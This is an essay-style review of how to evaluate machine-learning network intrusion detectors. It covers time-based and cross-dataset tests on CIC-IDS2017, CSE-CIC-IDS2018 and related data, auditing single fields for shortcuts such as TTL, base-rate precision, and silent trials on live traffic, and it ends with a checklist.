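In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) trained a LightGBM detector on the Monday-to-Thursday traffic of CIC-IDS2017, without addresses, ports or timestamps, and tested it on Friday's traffic. It detected 8.2% of Friday's attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.02%. In a random split of the same dataset, LightGBM had detected 99.8% of attacks. It had some extra fields in that test, but they made little difference to its scores.

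Friday's attacks were distributed floods, port scans and botnet traffic. With the extra fields, the detector caught 18.2% of the flood flows, 0.1% of the scans and none of the 329 botnet flows. Its AUC was still about 0.85, so it usually gave attacks higher scores than benign flows, but most of the attack scores were below the alarm threshold.

Bouke and colleagues also replayed all 703,000 Friday flows in order, in 20 equal windows, without changing the detector. It caught at most 0.5% of the attacks in six consecutive windows, and between 10% and 25% in the next six. They attribute the worse period to the flood and the better one to the port scans. The recall figures for the separate attacks suggest the opposite, so they may have mislabelled the two periods. Either way, an average for the whole day would have hidden hours in which the detector missed almost all the attacks.

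Friday differs from the other days in both its date and its attacks, so this test cannot show which difference caused the misses. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) separates the two by dividing 875,951 flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 in three ways, each with 60% of the flows for training. The table gives macro-F1 over fifteen classes.

| Training data | Random forest | LightGBM | Neural network |
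|---|---|---|---|
| Random 60% | 0.807 | 0.824 | 0.786 |
| Earliest 60% of each class | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.796 |
| Earliest 60% of the whole recording | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.021 |

Scores hardly changed when the test flows were later examples of familiar classes. They collapsed when the data were cut at one point in time regardless of class, because seven attack types then occurred only after the cut. A classifier cannot assign a label it never saw in training, so its recall on those seven types had to be zero. The random forest also flagged only 0.11% of the benign flows, so it mostly labelled the new attacks as benign rather than as another attack.

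The small change in the second row does not show that detectors stay accurate over time, because the early and late parts of an attack class can come from one session, so the test flows may be only minutes or hours newer than the training flows. Time-ordered tests also depend on reading the dates correctly. The dataset's timestamps put the day before the month, and software that reads the month first reduces the ten recording days to two.

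*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports a similar comparison on the corrected CIC-IDS2017. When the test flows were the latest 30% of each class, a random forest still detected 99.5% of the known attacks, but its false positive rate rose from the intended 1% to 1.6%. Detection was much lower for attack types left out of training. In the random split, the random forest detected an average of 76.2% of the flows from a left-out type, and XGBoost detected 40.2%.

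Changes over years may be more serious. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* makes the general point that a single short recording cannot show how traffic drifts, however researchers divide it. Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann (2025), in *MAWIFlow Benchmark*, therefore built a dataset from the MAWI backbone recordings, with samples from 2011 to 2021. Tree-based detectors did well on traffic from a single period but significantly worse on later traffic. In the related task of recognising applications, *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) found that random splits raised performance by at least 3.5% over time-based ones.

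The machines, routes and exporter settings stay largely the same during a time-ordered test on one network. A detector that relies on a TTL threshold can therefore pass this test and still fail on another network, so it also needs to be tested there.

| Test | What is new | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Whole campaigns held out | attack session, sometimes the tool | network and machines |
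| Later flows of each attack type | date | network and attack types |
| One attack type left out | attack type | network and benign traffic |
| Another network | machines, routes, benign traffic, usually the attacks | field definitions, if the exporter is the same |

### Testing on another network

In a cross-dataset test, researchers must fix the whole detector, including the threshold and any scaling of the fields, before it processes the target data. El Mahdaouy and colleagues recommend calculating the averages and ranges for scaling from the training data alone.

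Campos moved three models between CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. One of them, AdaBoost, adds simple trees one at a time and gives more weight to records the earlier trees got wrong. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

| Source → target | Model | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 → 2018 | Random forest | 68.3% | 11% | 0.787 | 0.776 |
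| | AdaBoost | 36.7% | 7% | 0.648 | 0.517 |
| | XGBoost | 23.5% | 0.1% | 0.617 | 0.381 |
| | Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0.500 | 0.73 |
| 2018 → 2017 | Random forest | 40.1% | 9% | 0.658 | 0.459 |
| | AdaBoost | 63.3% | 32% | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| | XGBoost | 29.5% | 21% | 0.543 | 0.274 |
| | Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0.500 | 0.33 |

The random forest trained on the 2017 data had an F1 of 0.776 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, only about 0.04 above the score from flagging every flow. In the other direction, its F1 was 0.459, which was 0.13 above the score from flagging every flow in that test set. Campos had reduced the benign flows in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from about 13.5 million to 2 million, so attacks made up 58% of the test data. With the original 17%, the same recall and false positive rate would give an F1 of about 0.62. Balanced accuracy was still higher when the forest was trained on the 2017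 data.

A paper can also report generalisation without moving a detector. In *From Detection to Response*, Islam and Saha (2026) trained one set of neural networks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and another, with a different design, on UNSW-NB15. They tested each set on held-out flows from its own dataset and got accuracies of 99.84% and 95.30%. They compare these figures under the heading "Cross-Dataset Generalization" and conclude that their system generalises strongly. The figures show only that similar training methods work on both recordings. The random forest that Hossain and colleagues moved between datasets lost more than half of its accuracy.

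The mistake matters more here because the UNSW-NB15 networks kept the features `sttl` and `ct_state_ttl`. Islam and Saha's system passes influential fields to a language model, which writes a report for security staff. The system explains a TTL of 245 as a possible sign of forged packets. On another network, that value could come from a device that starts at 255 and is ten hops away.

If a detector fails on the target, a small labelled sample can help show whether its threshold or its ranking is at fault. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* trained a random forest to tell benign flows from distributed floods in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then applied it to two days of CIC-DDoS2019, a dataset from the same Canadian institute. It used the earliest flows of each day to adjust the model's probabilities and tested on the rest. It measured ranking quality by the area under the precision-recall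 curve, averaged over the two classes, where about 0.5 indicates poor ranking.

| Test day | Labelled target flows | MCC | False positive rate | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | none | −0.043 | 0.6% | 0.551 |
| | 1% | 0.065 | 3.7% | 0.540 |
| | 10% | 0.249 | 18.6% | 0.539 |
| Day 2 | none | −0.078 | 0.8% | 0.874 |
| | 1% | 0.712 | 17.7% | 0.870 |
| | 10% | 0.693 | 26.8% | 0.870 |

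On day 2, the model already ranked flows well, so adjusting its decision threshold recovered much of its performance. On day 1, the ranking was poor and the adjustment helped little. The match between the model's confidence and its accuracy improved greatly on both days, so it did not show which model was still nearly useless. Even on day 2, the adjusted model flagged at least 17.7% of benign flows, which would be far too many for most networks.

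The comparison also depended on matching the fields correctly. The two datasets use different names for many of the same fields, so comparing column names alone found 24 shared fields instead of 45. Using only those 24 would have discarded almost half of the shared fields, and any resulting drop in performance would have been wrongly attributed to the new network.

### Auditing one field at a time

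Before the cross-dataset test, the tester checks for shortcuts one field at a time. Following Atif and Ali, the tester trains a one-threshold classifier on each field and flags any field with an F1 above 0.90 on equal numbers of attacks and benign flows. Bouke and colleagues report an AUC of 0.989 for the source TTL in a sample of 200,000 flows from UNSW-NB15.

Testing a field with a single threshold can miss a shortcut that takes two thresholds to isolate. Suppose benign flows are spread evenly over a ten-hour recording and all the attacks happen in the fifth hour. The best single threshold on the start time flags everything before the end of the fifth hour. It catches every attack but also flags half of the benign flows, for an F1 of 0.80, so the field passes the audit. A tree with two splits can isolate the fifth hour, flag only a tenth of the benign flows and reach 0.95. Testing each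 field with a small tree as well takes little compute. Repeating the audit for each attack type also helps, because a field may identify only one of them.

A high score does not prove that a field is a shortcut, so someone who understands networks has to judge each flagged field, mainly by whether its value would stay the same if someone launched the same attack from another machine on another network. A start time or a TTL would change, but the interval between a piece of malware's check-ins probably would not.

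Testers can use the same knowledge to spot results that are too good. Campos was surprised that a detector recognised many cross-site scripting attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, because the evidence of these attacks is normally in the web page content, which flow records leave out. Campos suspects the detector had learned packet timing, flow lengths or byte counts that resulted from how the researchers simulated the attack.

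SHAP rankings can add candidates to the list but should not replace the single-field test. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of explanation-method and model combinations on each of four datasets. The two field rankings in a pair had an average correlation of only 0.26 to 0.31, and their top five fields overlapped by 17% to 32%. A tester who relied on one ranking could easily miss a field that came first in another.

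The last stage is to retrain without the doubtful fields and measure the effect on another network. Trying every combination of the doubtful groups also catches shortcuts that can replace each other. The tester should use a second dataset to choose among the versions and then score the chosen one once on a third, which Atif and Ali did not do. The third dataset should not come from the laboratory that produced the source dataset.

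### How many alarms would be real?

Benchmark datasets usually contain a much larger share of attacks than real networks do. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* calls an unrealistic share in the test set spatial bias. A tester can correct for it with the detector's recall *r*, its false positive rate *f* and the expected share of attacks *p*:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

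Atif and Ali's best transferred detector had a recall of 0.8707 and a false positive rate of 0.2748 on a test set that was half attacks. The table applies those rates to 100,000 flows.

| Share of attacks | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43,535 | 13,740 | 76% |
| 10% | 8,707 | 24,732 | 26% |
| 1% | 871 | 27,205 | 3.1% |
| 0.1% | 87 | 27,453 | 0.3% |

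If 1% of flows are attacks, about 97 of every 100 alarms are false. The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.88%, about a thirtieth of its measured value, for half of the alarms to be real. El Mahdaouy and colleagues trace this problem, known as the base-rate fallacy, to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson.

Small changes in the false positive rate matter for the same reason. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, the rate rose from 1% to 1.6% on later traffic, which would lower the share of alarms that are real from about 50% to 39% at this attack rate. High precision alone can also mislead. At the rates Bouke and colleagues measured on Friday's traffic, about 80% of alarms would be real, but the detector would miss 918 of every 1,000 attacks.

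### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the detector reads the target network's live traffic and records its alarms, but nothing blocks traffic and nobody relies on the results. It can reveal a high false positive rate without any labels. If the detector flags a share *a* of all flows, and attacks make up at most a share *p*, then

*f* ≥ (*a* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

because even a detector that caught every attack would have raised the remaining alarms on benign flows. At 1% attacks, Atif and Ali's detector would flag 28.1% of flows, which gives a false positive rate of at least 27.4%, almost exactly the measured value. Vela and Pellicer's trial on their own computer's traffic exposed this kind of failure.

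Unlabelled traffic also shows which fields have changed. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between a field's cumulative curves on the two networks, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Between CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CIC-DDoS2019, it was at least 0.20 for 33 of the 45 shared fields, including the average packet gap (0.758) and the packet rate (0.750). Some of the difference comes from the attacks, since CIC-DDoS2019 consists almost entirely of floods. A field with a large statistic is worth examining, but the change may not increase the detector's errors if the detector hardly uses that field.

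A silent trial cannot measure recall, because nobody knows which attacks the detector missed. The organisation can stage harmless attacks on its own network during the trial and count how many the detector catches. The staged attacks should run at different speeds and come from several machines with different operating systems and network positions. Otherwise they could all share one TTL or one packet gap, and the share caught would be a poor guide to how the detector handles attacks from elsewhere.

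### Checklist

1. Use the same exporter, timeouts and field definitions on both networks, and check that the software reads dates correctly.
2. Remove addresses and absolute times from the detector's input, but keep them for dividing and ordering the data.
3. Audit every field alone, with one threshold and with a small tree, and decide which doubtful fields to test further.
4. Test on whole campaigns that the detector did not see in training.
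5. Test on later traffic with familiar attacks, then separately with each attack type left out.
6. Choose the fields with a second network's labelled data, and score the finished detector once on a third network.
7. Report recall for each attack type, the false positive rate and the flag-everything baseline, and calculate precision at the share of attacks expected on the target.
8. Run a silent trial on the target network, with staged attacks, before anyone relies on the alarms.
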